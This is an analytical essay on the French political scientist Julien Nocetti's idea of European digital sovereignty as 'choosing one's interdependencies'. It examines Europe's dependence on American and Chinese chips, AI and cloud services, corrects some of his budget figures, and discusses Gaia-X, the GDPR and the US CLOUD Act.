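# Julien Nocetti on European digital and technological sovereignty

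## Who Julien Nocetti is and what he means by digital sovereignty

Julien Nocetti is a French political scientist who works on the geopolitics of digital technology and on Russian foreign policy. In his writing on Europe, he examines how far the European Union can make its own decisions about its data, networks and digital services when American and Chinese companies supply most of the underlying technology. European governments have been concerned with this question for more than a decade, and the ability to make such decisions is usually called digital sovereignty. The term is awkward because sovereignty in law means a state's supreme authority over its territory and its independence from other states, yet no European state makes, or plausibly could make, all the technology it uses. Nocetti's answer is to define digital sovereignty as the ability to choose one's interdependencies, a definition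 he gave in several versions between 2021 and 2023.

Nocetti came to digital sovereignty through his research on Russia. He holds a doctorate in political science from INALCO, the French institute for oriental languages, and worked from 2009 to 2019 at the Russia centre of the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a Paris think tank, according to his profile there (*Julien Nocetti*, Ifri). He has researched the Russian internet since 2010, studying political mobilisation through social networks and the state's attempts at control, according to his profile at GEODE, a Paris 8 University centre for the geopolitics of data (*Julien Nocetti*, GEODE). From 2019 to 2023 he taught international relations and strategic studies at the Saint-Cyr military academy. He remains an associate of Ifri and GEODE, and advises the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff (CAPS) on digital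 and technological affairs. He signed his 2021 and 2023 articles as a researcher, and the views in them are his own, not the ministry's.

### Three moments of exposure

In the article *L'Europe reste-t-elle une « colonie numérique » des États-Unis ?* ("Is Europe still a 'digital colony' of the United States?"), Nocetti (2021) divides Europe's discovery of its dependence into three moments. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American mass surveillance. Several European states called for laws to guarantee Europe's technological sovereignty, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, even proposed a European internet that followed the borders of the Schengen passport-free area. Her proposal failed, and Nocetti told French deputies on 11 March 2021 that it had met with incomprehension and that the Americans had brushed it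 aside (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Julien Nocetti*, 2021).

The years 2016 to 2018 brought a series of events rather than a single break. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which Nocetti describes as the exploitation of millions of people's data during the Brexit campaign and the 2016 American election, showed how hard it had become to tell political advertising from propaganda. In the same period, the European Commission opened competition cases against Apple (2016) and Google (from 2017). Nocetti thinks these cases freed European officials of an inhibition by showing them that they could hold the platforms to common rules, and that the cases also made Europe's dependence visible. During the Covid pandemic, from the spring of 2020, the large platforms kept states, companies and individuals connected, and governments saw how much this relied on American infrastructure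 and applications.

This history covers awareness of the dependence, but leaves open when and why the dependence arose. Its account of awareness is also open to dispute. Renaissance Numérique's *European technological sovereignty* (2022), a note from a French think tank on digital policy, singles out Snowden and Covid and leaves out the years between. The entrepreneur Tariq Krim starts much earlier, with the arrival of the commercial internet in the early 1990s. In his contribution to Annales des Mines' *Digital sovereignty* (2023), a journal issue that Nocetti edited, he looks for the causes at home, arguing that France let its telecoms industry decline, ran down the state's own computing and built growth on services from American platforms. Nocetti would not disagree with much of this, since his own account of Europe's position also gives Europeans a share of the blame.

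### Three terms that speakers run together

Around 2012, the debate was about who controlled the internet. Nocetti (2023) observes in *Souveraineté numérique* that artificial intelligence, 5G mobile networks, quantum computing and the supply of critical components have since widened it considerably. In a companion article also published in September 2023, *La souveraineté numérique, un instrument de politique étrangère*, he notes that people often mix up digital and technological sovereignty when they talk about 5G, and he distinguishes between the two.

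In Nocetti's account, digital sovereignty covers many fears: loss of control over data, cybersecurity risks, digital competitors to public services, and threats to civil liberties and democratic values. Technological sovereignty includes all of these and adds Europe's loss of independence in key technologies. Some of these technologies matter because strategic sectors such as defence and telecommunications already rely on them, and others, such as AI, because of what they will become. The term "strategic autonomy" has been part of the language of French defence since General de Gaulle's time, and it keeps a security or even military connotation when officials apply it to data infrastructure. In February 2021, Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, declared that there was no strategic autonomy without digital sovereignty. But a month later Nocetti told the deputies that the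 two notions collide, partly because member states do not agree on what autonomy covers.

Nocetti seems aware that a list of fears is an odd definition. In the 2021 article, he remarks that Europe's digital sovereignty is defined mostly by the gaps the continent would have to fill. Others have tried to define it more strictly. In *Europe : la souveraineté numérique au défi de l'autonomie technologique*, d'Agrain (2023), who heads Cigref, an association of large French users of digital technology, insists that sovereignty belongs only to states, although they may delegate its exercise to the EU. He thinks it makes little sense to call a company or a product sovereign. As an example, he cites Google Cloud, which offered businesses an online indicator of their own "digital sovereignty" to encourage them to buy its services.

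### Sovereignty over information

Nocetti draws on his training to explain that Russia and China mean something else by digital sovereignty. Both governments have long thought of it as sovereignty over information, in which the content people produce and exchange online matters at least as much as the physical infrastructure. They aim to keep foreign influences they consider subversive out of a "national" information space. Both have used the language of existential threat to justify tighter limits on expression and assembly, and both use law freely to keep the network under political control. Since 1998, Russia has also promoted the "sovereignty" or "security" of information at the United Nations, seeking allies among states already wary of Washington.

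Until the EU banned it in March 2022, the Russian state channel RT also used Europe's debate for Moscow's ends, running programmes and articles in France on the "absence" of digital sovereignty in Europe against the background of spying scandals between allies. Nocetti thinks the aim was to stir up an already polarised argument about the United States. He had made the same point to the deputies in 2021, saying that French doctrine should take it into account. He doesn't count the programmes or measure their effect, so this is a specialist's observation of a tactic, not proof that it worked. The tactic partly explains his caution about the language of servitude, since a French critic of American platforms and a Russian broadcaster could use much the same words.

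Controlling information does little to give a state control over technology. Russia has invoked sovereignty to get around sanctions on semiconductors, but its processor designer Baikal Electronics relied on Britain's ARM for architectures and Taiwan's TSMC for manufacturing. Both companies complied with the sanctions, and by 2023 Nocetti thought Russia risked a shortage that China was not necessarily inclined to relieve.

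He does not fully separate the European idea of digital sovereignty from the Russian and Chinese one. At a seminar in April 2022, he warned democracies against drifting towards authoritarian practice online and against borrowing American or Chinese terms, according to the organisers' summary, OFCE's *Compte rendu du séminaire « Théorie et économie politique de l'Europe »* (2022). Yet in September 2023 he wrote that hate speech and information manipulation had made the "cognitive" side of digital sovereignty impossible to dismiss. He does not say where protection against manipulation ends and control of content begins. At the 2022 seminar, he also noted that participants in the German debate have trouble with the vocabulary of sovereignty and speak instead of the self-determination of individuals.

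### Digital colony or capable actor

Nocetti sees two readings of Europe's position among Europeans. In the first, Europe has dropped out of digital history because others have stripped it of its political and economic autonomy. People who take this view describe Europe as a vassal, a ward or the "larder of three empires". The phrase "digital colony" comes from a French Senate report of March 2013, which warned of dependence on foreign powers and chronic digital underdevelopment three months before the Snowden revelations.

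Nocetti calls this view pessimistic but partly true. European countries helped Big Tech expand, and they moved production abroad without foreseeing that they would be caught between American dominance and Chinese ambition. But he objects that the view focuses almost entirely on states, although individuals also have an interest in deciding about their digital lives. He also thinks sovereignty as conceived in the 2010s tends to obscure interdependence, which he regards as the defining feature of the age. In the 2022 seminar, he added that people in the French debate could fixate on the American giants and miss the rest of the problem.

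The opposite reading starts from the belief that Europe can act. In 2021 Nocetti supported it with three claims: the value of European technology companies had quadrupled in five years, Europe had the largest number of top AI scientists, and it had more software developers than the United States. This is the weakest evidence in the article. He took the claims about scientists and developers from a December 2020 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and repeated them from the same speech in 2023. That year he also repeated the fourfold rise in value, but over seven years instead of five. Either growth had stopped between 2021 and 2023, or nobody had updated the figure. Nocetti adds his own reservation that skilled people are an asset only if Europe can keep them.

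By September 2023 he no longer thought the two readings were incompatible. In the article on foreign policy, he wrote that the EU knows how to profit from its technological excellence but stumbles because it has never thought through the geopolitics of its political project. This claim is more interesting than either reading because it places the weakness in politics rather than engineering. The older phrase is still in use, however. In March 2026, the French parliament opened hearings on digital dependence under Philippe Latombe, the deputy who had questioned Nocetti in 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2026). When the promoters of EuroStack, an initiative to reduce Europe's dependence in digital infrastructure, came before the Assemblée, their introduction again described Europe as a "digital colony" under American companies.

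### Choosing one's interdependencies

In 2021, Latombe began by asking Nocetti what digital sovereignty meant. Nocetti replied that many people had tried to define it and that he was not certain he could add anything new, but that it could consist in being able to choose our interdependencies. He explained that this implied choice, strategies, means and capacities, and that it meant accepting that Europe and the rest of the world rely on each other. He was criticising a style of argument from the previous decade that he found narrowly national, almost a caricature, and oblivious to how globalised the economy remained.

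Nocetti ends his autumn 2021 article with the formula, and it reappears almost word for word in the 2023 introduction. He had used it before the deputies to define sovereignty, but in print he presents it as the way for Europe to overcome its "technological precariousness". D'Agrain gives a similar definition in the same 2023 issue, where sovereignty requires that a state can assess, decide and act for itself, so that it can choose its dependencies and the means of mastering them. But he writes "dependencies" rather than "interdependencies", and the difference matters. Interdependence implies that the other side also needs something from Europe. If it needs little, Europe can only choose whom to depend on, which leaves it much less freedom.

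Nocetti's own test case is 5G. Europe had been the Chinese equipment maker Huawei's largest market outside China since 2013, and most of the company's growth came from there before the first American sanctions. Huawei had a system ready to install, though it carried possible security risks. In 2019 and 2020 American diplomats threatened Britain, Germany and France with various consequences if they let the company into their networks. On paper, Europe was unlikely to get a better opportunity to choose. It had suppliers of its own in Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden, and Nocetti pointed out to the deputies that the United States had not mastered the full range of 5G technology.

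Yet in 2021 Nocetti wrote that the member states were still acting separately although European solutions existed, and in 2023 he still saw the affair as evidence of Europe's lack of cohesion towards China. His formula therefore describes only what Europe failed to do, since it had alternatives but made no common decision. The British example fits the formula less well. Britain, which had just left the EU, turned away from Chinese suppliers in the summer of 2020, and Nocetti observed that this automatically drew it back towards Washington. A government that changes suppliers under an ally's threats has in some sense chosen an interdependency, though hardly the kind he had in mind. Choosing an equipment maker also doesn't settle who supplies the advanced chips that form part of the backbone of 5G networks, and Europe's own chipmakers have little room for manoeuvre.

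### Alternatives and thresholds

The main objection to the formula is that choice requires alternatives. *Une souveraineté numérique indispensable*, from ARCSI, a French association of information-security specialists, also ties autonomy of decision to the choice of interdependence, but only if several technological solutions are industrially and commercially viable. Mobile networks met that condition, but cloud computing, where American companies dominate, meets it much less well. The objection applies more to the formula than to Nocetti's argument behind it. His explanation included "means and capacities" from the beginning, which gives him a partial reply, because Europe creates alternatives by building capacity.

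Pierre Noro, who spoke alongside Nocetti at the 2022 seminar, argued that Europe derives its digital needs from the American tools already on offer instead of defining them for itself. The French state, for example, chose Microsoft to host its medical database without a call for tenders, so it never had to set out what it needed. If Noro is right, a buyer could choose freely among ten suppliers and still be dependent in the way that matters most. Nocetti's formula does not account for this kind of dependence.

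The formula also sets no limit on dependence. A government might deliberately choose a dependence and later find that it can no longer get out. In *Souveraineté technologique et cyber*, Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie (2026) complain that technological sovereignty often serves as a general framework, sometimes as a slogan and rarely as an object of rigorous analysis, even though the reality can be seen in market shares and dependencies. By that standard, the formula needs a measure of how much dependence, on whom and in which technology, amounts to loss of control.

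Renaissance Numérique's *Dialogue Stratégique Franco-Britannique « Construire ensemble l'avenir de l'Europe »* (2026), a contribution to a Franco-British meeting in June 2026, defines the goal in terms close to Nocetti's, as choosing dependencies instead of suffering them. It asks at what threshold of dependence a political power loses control of its choices, whether to a foreign state or to a private company. The think tank argues that the degree of control needed varies by layer, from raw materials and chips up to platforms and AI. Replacing civil servants' office software, for instance, would be largely cosmetic without an industrial strategy for the lower layers. The think tank wants at least one credible European alternative for every essential service, starting with payments. This provides a usable minimum and answers part of the objection about choice. It leaves the thresholds themselves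 to future work and proposes that France and Britain map them together with the Commission.

The resemblance to Nocetti is not independent confirmation, because he has worked with Renaissance Numérique. The think tank's *Julien Nocetti* dates his association with it to 2014. Chrétien and Drouard (2022), in *European technological sovereignty*, list him in the working group for the 2022 note, together with employees of Google, Microsoft, Apple and Huawei. The 2026 text draws heavily on that note, which had already asked the threshold question. By contrast, a European Parliament resolution of January 2026, passed by 471 votes to 68, describes sovereignty as the capacity to strengthen Europe's means, resilience and security by reducing strategic dependencies. The summary in the Parlement européen's *Texte adopté du Parlement, lecture unique* (2026) adds avoiding reliance on foreign actors and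 single suppliers. Reduced dependency is easier to check than choice, since one can count suppliers.

Nocetti came closest to proposing a measure of his own at the 2022 seminar, when he argued for ranking Europe's dependencies by how critical they are, with semiconductors as the leading example. With such a ranking, a government would know which dependence to tackle first, but not how much of it to accept.

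## Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology

Nocetti gave most of his account of Europe's individual dependencies in 2021, at the hearing and in the "digital colony" article. He starts with how the United States exercises power, then covers chips, AI, cloud computing and public funding. His overall diagnosis has held up well, but several of his figures have not, and a few were wrong when he gave them.

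### Power through money and data

Nocetti told deputies at the Assemblée nationale that American leaders understood before anyone else, and even before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, that they would lose effective control of territory but could keep their power by mastering what he called *signes hors-sol*, signs detached from the ground, mainly money and data. Finance came first, then the internet and the global digital economy. He thinks Europeans, particularly the French, have trouble seeing this because they think about international relations in terms of space and borders. He offered no evidence that anyone in Washington planned this, and the growth of Google or Amazon has simpler commercial explanations.

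Nocetti's claim that American power no longer depends on territory is in tension with his claim that everything has to pass through American territory for the United States to "master" these signs. As evidence for the second claim, he gave the one figure he asked the deputies to remember, that 90% of the data produced in Europe passes through US territory at some point. He gave no source, and the figure is hard to interpret because much of the data that European factories, hospitals and phones produce never leaves the building.

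The nearest current figures measure storage rather than traffic, so they can't confirm or refute the 90% figure. Buhler (2026), in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance*, puts the American share of the world's data storage capacity at about 45%, or more than 70% including data centres that American companies own in other countries. European companies' data centres account for less than 5%. The gap between 45% and 70% suggests that ownership matters more than the route the data takes, so Nocetti's argument is stronger without the 90% figure. The US CLOUD Act applies to data that American companies store abroad, so an American court can order one of them to hand over a file that has never left Frankfurt.

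Buhler, a former French diplomat, also explains the mechanism more clearly, with an account he takes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Networks run through a few hubs that are hard to avoid, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. The hub need not be in that state. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, is under Belgian jurisdiction, but it cut off Iranian banks in 2012 because of American pressure, applied through an EU regulation.

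Nocetti also argued that the large platforms are gradually taking over functions of states. He said that Google Maps is the best land register in the world, that Facebook probably holds more data on its users than any civil registry ever will, and that Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, might become a single currency linking African states before the African Union could create one. These examples are better evidence of the platforms' scale than of a transfer of sovereignty. A land register matters because courts accept it as proof of who owns a field, and Google Maps provides no such proof. Facebook and its partners had already changed Libra's name to Diem by the time of the hearing, and they sold its assets in early 2022 without ever launching it.

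Buhler gives better support for the monetary side of Nocetti's argument. By Buhler's figures, American-controlled companies handle 61% of transactions in the euro area, and 98% of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) are in dollars. Visa and Mastercard gained their role in euro-area payments without replacing any state's currency.

### Chips

In his 2021 article, Nocetti described an almost total loss of European autonomy in chips. At the hearing, he said that Europe depends on American companies for design, Taiwanese companies for manufacture, and Chinese, British and Singaporean companies for other stages of the supply chain. Europe's large chipmakers, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, are relatively small by world standards.

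The United States doesn't control the whole chip supply chain either. Qualcomm, Apple and Intel lead in design, but American companies rely on TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which is why Donald Trump pressed it to move some production to Arizona. Nocetti saw the same motive in the American company Nvidia's attempt to buy Britain's ARM. He told the deputies that the deal had apparently collapsed, but regulators were still reviewing it, and Nvidia didn't abandon it until February 2022.

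The United States has leverage because it holds a strong position at certain stages of production. In May 2019 Trump imposed an embargo on Huawei, which he gradually extended to suppliers anywhere in the world that used American equipment. A Taiwanese factory selling to a Chinese customer could therefore fall under American rules because it used American machines.

The article leaves out Europe's strongest source of leverage, the Dutch company ASML. It has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all depend on it. ASML is the best example of the mutual reliance that Nocetti assumes in his definition of sovereignty. Buhler mentions it only in a note, where he adds that Europe has no legal means of restricting exports comparable to those of the United States. That is largely right, although the Dutch government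 has required licences to export some of ASML's machines since September 2023, largely at American urging. Europe has mostly used this leverage to support American policy.

Nocetti (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et politique internationale*, reported that the United States and its allies, including Europe, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, made nearly 79% of the world's chips in 2017, against 15% for China. That share was reassuring as long as Europeans thought of the alliance as one supplier, but it gives little indication of what Europe could do if the pressure came from Washington.

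Europe's share of world chip production has since stuck at around 10%, according to Buhler. The EU's €43 billion Chips Act of 2023 was supposed to double the share to 20% by 2030, and in June 2026 the Commission proposed a revised version because the figure had not moved. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), from the inquiry that Latombe chaired, quotes estimates that European countries made 40% of the world's electronic components in the early 1990s and that their share later fell to 7%. By Buhler's estimate, Nvidia accounts for 90% of sales of the processors used to train AI models, and it has them made in Asia.

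Europe's dependence on China for ordinary chips can also be a weak point. Le Picard (2026), in *Révolution numérique, chambardement économique*, recalls the dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap, technically unremarkable chips. When the Dutch authorities tried to take back control of it in 2025, China restricted exports and threatened the supply of parts to European carmakers. Nocetti's 2021 account concentrates on advanced chips and gives China a minor place in Europe's supply, so it would have given readers no reason to look for this weakness.

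### Artificial intelligence

Nocetti's 2019 study describes the United States and China as a duopoly in AI. Their companies collected the most data and hired the best experts. Better data produced better systems, which attracted more users and therefore more data. Britain, Canada and France had first-rate laboratories but lacked large data sets and large enough venture capital funds. Some observers already thought the American and Chinese lead was impossible to close.

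He supported this with two figures, which he repeated in 2021. The United States and China would capture 70% of the economic gains from AI by 2030, and of the world's 4,500 AI companies, about half operated in the United States and a third in China. The first figure is a forecast by the consultancy PwC, and the second counts all companies equally, whatever their size. Neither measures capability well, but later events have confirmed the American and Chinese lead that both suggest.

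Nocetti's conclusion has held up better than his explanation for it. In 2019 he put data first, writing that the size of the databases mattered more than the length of the code. He compared China, with its 802 million internet users and few limits on collecting their data, to a Saudi Arabia of data. Since then, the cost of computing power has become at least as serious an obstacle. Le Picard, who also works at Ifri, argues that AI has brought software back to the economics of heavy industry, where companies must invest enormous sums in physical plant before they earn anything. On this account, Nocetti's remark about venture capital was more important than his point about data, because Europe can have the researchers and the data and still be unable to pay for the machines.

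American companies dominate the AI market in 2026 even more than Nocetti expected. Buhler estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic meet 90% of consumer demand for AI and, together with Google, 70% of business demand. Europe's best-known competitor, Mistral of Paris, started only in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML that valued it at €11.7 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is spending about $180 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A funding round isn't directly comparable to a year's capital spending, but the nearly hundredfold difference leaves little doubt that Alphabet can build on a much larger scale than Mistral.

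American dominance means that Europe's access to technology can depend on a decision in Washington, a risk that Nocetti's economic figures don't measure. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, on grounds of national security, to deny foreign nationals access to its advanced models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Europeans did not lose such models for good, because Anthropic put a newer version of Fable on general release in November.

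China offers a way round this. Chinese companies sell models that are somewhat less capable than American ones but cost about a tenth as much, and customers can run them on their own servers. The leading company is DeepSeek, whose model surprised the American industry in January 2025. Buhler contrasts the Chinese models with American ones that run only on servers under American control. He overstates the difference, since Meta and OpenAI have also published models that anyone can run, as has Mistral. Still, European buyers now have a real choice of interdependence within the duopoly Nocetti described, though not one that he or most European governments would welcome.

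### Cloud computing and Gaia-X

Nocetti calls the cloud the keystone of a European data economy. In 2021 the main European cloud project was Gaia-X, which twenty-two French and German companies had backed since 2019. Its promoters wanted a federation rather than a European Amazon. Existing providers would keep their own data centres but follow common European standards, so that national data hubs could connect through an open-source infrastructure.

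The plan depended on interoperability, which means that a customer can combine services from several providers or switch between them without rebuilding everything. This requires the providers' systems to accept the same commands, and in practice many of those commands come from the market leaders. For example, Amazon's method for storing and retrieving files became so common that European companies such as OVHcloud and Scaleway made their own storage compatible with it. This is convenient for customers, but it lets Amazon decide which commands its European competitors support.

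Nocetti objected that if Gaia-X's members made their systems interoperable immediately, they would have to use Amazon's and Microsoft's infrastructure, because European providers already depended on those companies' standards. To avoid this, Europe would first have to write its own technical standards and then pay companies to adopt them. In 2021 it had not clearly defined such standards, and few companies used them.

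Gaia-X made matters worse by admitting foreign companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Palantir, Huawei and Alibaba could all take part in the discussions and follow the project's progress. Two critics whom Nocetti cites called Gaia-X a Trojan horse for Big Tech. Nocetti is more measured, and says these companies had considerable influence because the Europeans relied on their standards. They would have had that influence even if Gaia-X had excluded them. There was also a practical case for admitting them, since a federation without the providers that most European customers used would have connected very little.

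Scaleway, a founding member of Gaia-X, left in November 2021 in protest at the role of foreign companies. Gaia-X survives as an association that writes rules and labels for trustworthy cloud services and for sharing data within industries such as car manufacturing. It has not exactly failed, given its original aims, but it has not reduced the dependence that made people interested in it.

In the second quarter of 2021, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 69% of the European cloud market, according to Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*. European providers had less than 16%, down from 27% at the start of 2017. Those figures came from Synergy Research Group, whose *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives the three American companies 70%. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017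 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Their share stopped falling in 2022, and the largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

In November 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reported that European companies and public bodies were turning more often to local providers, although the three American companies still dominated. Those three also received 67% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), so the European market is about as concentrated as the world market. Europe's particular problem is that all three companies answer to a foreign government. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Google was gaining on Amazon, and that Anthropic and SpaceX, which also answer to a foreign government, had entered the world's top ten providers for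 the first time.

The French inquiry of 2026 shows that dependence is uneven even within a single state. French ministries host most of their systems themselves and buy commercial hosting mainly from European providers, which is reason enough to be wary of Nocetti's 90% figure. But they rely heavily on three American suppliers for basic software: Microsoft for operating systems and office tools, Oracle for databases, and VMware for the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones. State-owned companies systematically use non-European clouds, which worries the Assemblée nationale.

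The inquiry estimates that French public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European companies and could already replace €1 billion of it with other products. If that is right, two thirds of this dependence comes from purchasing habits more than from missing technology. The remaining third is likely to be harder to replace. New data centres may not help much, because the inquiry expects most of the projects planned in France to benefit the large American cloud companies. In his foreword, Latombe wrote that France had not really made progress since 2021.

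### Public money and company money

Nocetti's 2021 article compared the budgets of two EU programmes for 2021 to 2027 with those of American companies to show how little Europe was investing. Digital Europe, which helps bring digital technologies to market, had €6.8 billion, and Horizon Europe, which funds research in all fields, €81.4 billion. Most of the numbers in the comparison are wrong.

| | Nocetti's figure | Corrected figure |
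|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe, per year | €0.8 billion | €0.97 billion |
| Horizon Europe, per year | €13.6 billion | €11.6 billion |
| Alphabet, research and development | €13.3 billion | About €24 billion in 2020 ($27.6 billion) |
| Amazon, investment in 2018 | About €44 billion, implied by his percentage | About €24 billion on technology and content ($28.8 billion), or €36 billion with purchases of property and equipment |

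The corrected company figures come from Amazon's and Alphabet's annual reports, converted at average exchange rates. Nocetti seems to have divided Horizon Europe's budget by six years instead of seven, and his figure for Alphabet is close to what the company spent in 2016 or 2017. These two errors led him to conclude that the EU's whole research programme almost matched Alphabet's research budget, when in 2020 it came to slightly less than half of that budget. He overstated the gap with Amazon. Digital Europe's annual budget equalled about 4% of Amazon's spending on technology and content in 2018, or 2.7% with property and equipment included, not 1.8%. His point still holds after both corrections, and the one for Alphabet strengthens it.

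The choice of what to compare is a more serious weakness. Nocetti leaves out the 20% of the EU's €750 billion recovery plan that, earlier in the same article, he says would go to the Commission's digital ambitions. That is €150 billion, or about twenty-two times the budget of Digital Europe. He also leaves out member states' own research spending. By Buhler's figures, governments in the EU and the United States both spend 0.7% of GDP on research. The difference comes from American companies, which spend nearly twice as much on research as European ones, relative to GDP.

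Eleven of the world's fifty largest corporate research budgets belong to European companies, but 58% of that money goes into cars. Volkswagen spent €20 billion on research in 2024. SAP, the largest European company in software and internet services, spent €5 billion and ranked forty-sixth. The five American Big Tech companies together spent about $240 billion that year, against about $290 billion for all private companies in the EU. Buhler uses a group of economists' term, "middle technology trap", for this pattern, in which companies keep improving mature products while others develop new industries.

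Nocetti also criticised the EU programmes for dividing their money among many competing projects. This can be stimulating at the research stage, but it leaves many results unused outside the laboratory. A larger budget would not solve this by itself. For 2028 to 2034, the Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund of €409 billion, or about €58 billion a year, which would cover far more than digital technology.

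Infrastructure spending now far exceeds any figure in the 2021 comparison. Buhler estimated in July that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will spend about $720 billion on data centres, servers and other capital equipment in 2026. This is separate from their research budgets and is three times what the five Big Tech companies spent on research in 2024.

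## EU regulation as an instrument of power

Europe has fallen far behind in digital investment, but it can still write rules that American companies must follow if they want European customers. Le Monde Informatique's *La souveraineté ne se décrète pas, elle se construit* (2026) treats it as a paradox that Europe is the world champion of regulation yet wholly dependent on American suppliers. Nocetti thinks Europe relies on rules because it lacks comparable companies, and he doubts that rules can make up for them indefinitely.

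### Rules in place of companies

In his 2021 article, Nocetti wrote that Europe has given up the classic attributes of power, which leaves its capacity to produce rules as its main political resource. Such rules can shape conduct abroad by disciplining other players and making them more predictable. But this influence lasts only if Europe maintains or increases its capacities, as the United States and China are already doing. In September 2023, he wrote that the EU defends a digital model based on values, such as data protection, fair competition and adequate taxation, because it has no leading digital companies.

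Political scientists call this normative power, meaning influence that comes from setting rules others adopt rather than from force or market dominance. Nocetti draws on Zaki Laïdi, whose 2008 book on Europe is called *La norme sans la force* ("Norms without force"). He also cites Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who explains the mechanism in *The Brussels Effect* (2020).

Bradford's mechanism requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it too costly to vary their products or practices from one country to another. A company will then voluntarily follow the European rule everywhere. Having paid to comply, it may also lobby its own government to impose the rule on its competitors.

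Nocetti cites Bradford in support, but her theory fits poorly with the last step of his argument. None of her conditions requires the regulator to have digital companies of its own. A market of 450 million people may be enough. Nocetti doesn't explain which capacities Europe needs or how losing them would weaken its rules.

After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on iPhones worldwide, as Bradford would predict. When the EU required it to allow rival app stores, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. In 2024 it also withheld new AI features from European users, citing EU competition rules. Companies can vary software by country much more easily than hardware, so they can comply locally or withdraw a service. Europe can tolerate a withdrawal if it has alternatives, but the loss of a major cloud service would be very hard to bear. Nocetti is therefore probably right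 that capacity matters, though more for enforcing rules than for writing them.

### The GDPR as a good and a bad example

Nocetti's test case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. At the Assemblée nationale hearing in March 2021, he called it both a good and a bad example of Europe asserting itself.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations established in the EU, and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. For example, a Texan shop that targets customers in Lyon has to comply. Nocetti singles out three new principles: companies are accountable for protecting data, their subcontractors share the responsibility, and products must protect privacy by design and by default.

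The GDPR is a good example of EU regulation that had influence abroad. Nocetti told the deputies that it had attracted great interest in some American states and was being widely discussed in China. Eight months later, China's own personal data law took effect, with many similar provisions, including reach beyond its borders. But the law did little to restrain surveillance by the Chinese state. The European model had spread as a way of regulating companies, without the protection of fundamental freedoms that was supposed to distinguish it.

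The GDPR is a bad example of regulation as an instrument of power because it did not include an industrial policy. In the 2021 article, Nocetti writes that the EU's focus on values led it to avoid the questions of how to create a European data industry and how to reconcile private data with the data that states use for security. He suggests reading the GDPR as an attempt to loosen Europe's dependence on the United States, and notes that it came into application at the height of Trump's complaints about Europe. But that timing is weak evidence of the law's purpose, because the Commission had proposed it in January 2012, before even the Snowden revelations. It was mainly a data protection law, so the lack of an industrial policy is less surprising.

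The EU's Court of Justice struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, then a record under the GDPR, for continuing such transfers. Two months later the Commission approved a third agreement. Philippe Latombe, the deputy who had questioned Nocetti in 2021, challenged it in the EU's General Court, lost in September 2025 and appealed.

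Critics of regulation go further than Nocetti and argue that the GDPR harmed smaller companies. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the law took effect, and that Google's relative position improved. If so, a law that Nocetti sees as a way to reduce dependence on American companies strengthened one of them, at least for a time.

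These studies don't show that regulation caused Europe's lag. Developers outside Europe bore the costs too, and Google, Amazon and Facebook had won their European markets before 2018. Bradford has since replied to the critics, attributing the lag to Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Her explanation fits the timing better, though the costs to small companies are still a good reason to write simpler rules.

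### The CLOUD Act and American sanctions

In March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies store abroad. Nocetti told the deputies that such provisions had amply circumvented the GDPR from the beginning. Six months later, he was more cautious in print, writing that the Act simply formalised an existing practice and gave magistrates an essential tool, since cross-border investigations increasingly depend on electronic evidence. He still thought it could create conflicts between laws and put companies in a difficult position.

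The printed version is more accurate, but it understates what changed. American prosecutors had long demanded data stored abroad, but Microsoft refused to hand over emails held in Dublin, and a federal appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act more in response to Microsoft's challenge than to the EU. The case was before the Supreme Court at the time, and the Act settled the dispute in the government's favour.

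The US CLOUD Act can undermine the GDPR, under which a foreign court order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company that receives an American order for data in Ireland may be unable to comply with both laws. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened.

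Latombe asked whether Europe should give its own law some extraterritorial reach, so that it applied to people, companies or data outside its territory. Nocetti thought this would be natural, since the Americans openly use their law for strategic ends. He also thought sanctions had become so important in geopolitics that Europe needed tools of its own. He expected American national interests to prevail whichever party held the White House, citing the penalties the United States imposed on French banks and energy companies over Iran under Barack Obama.

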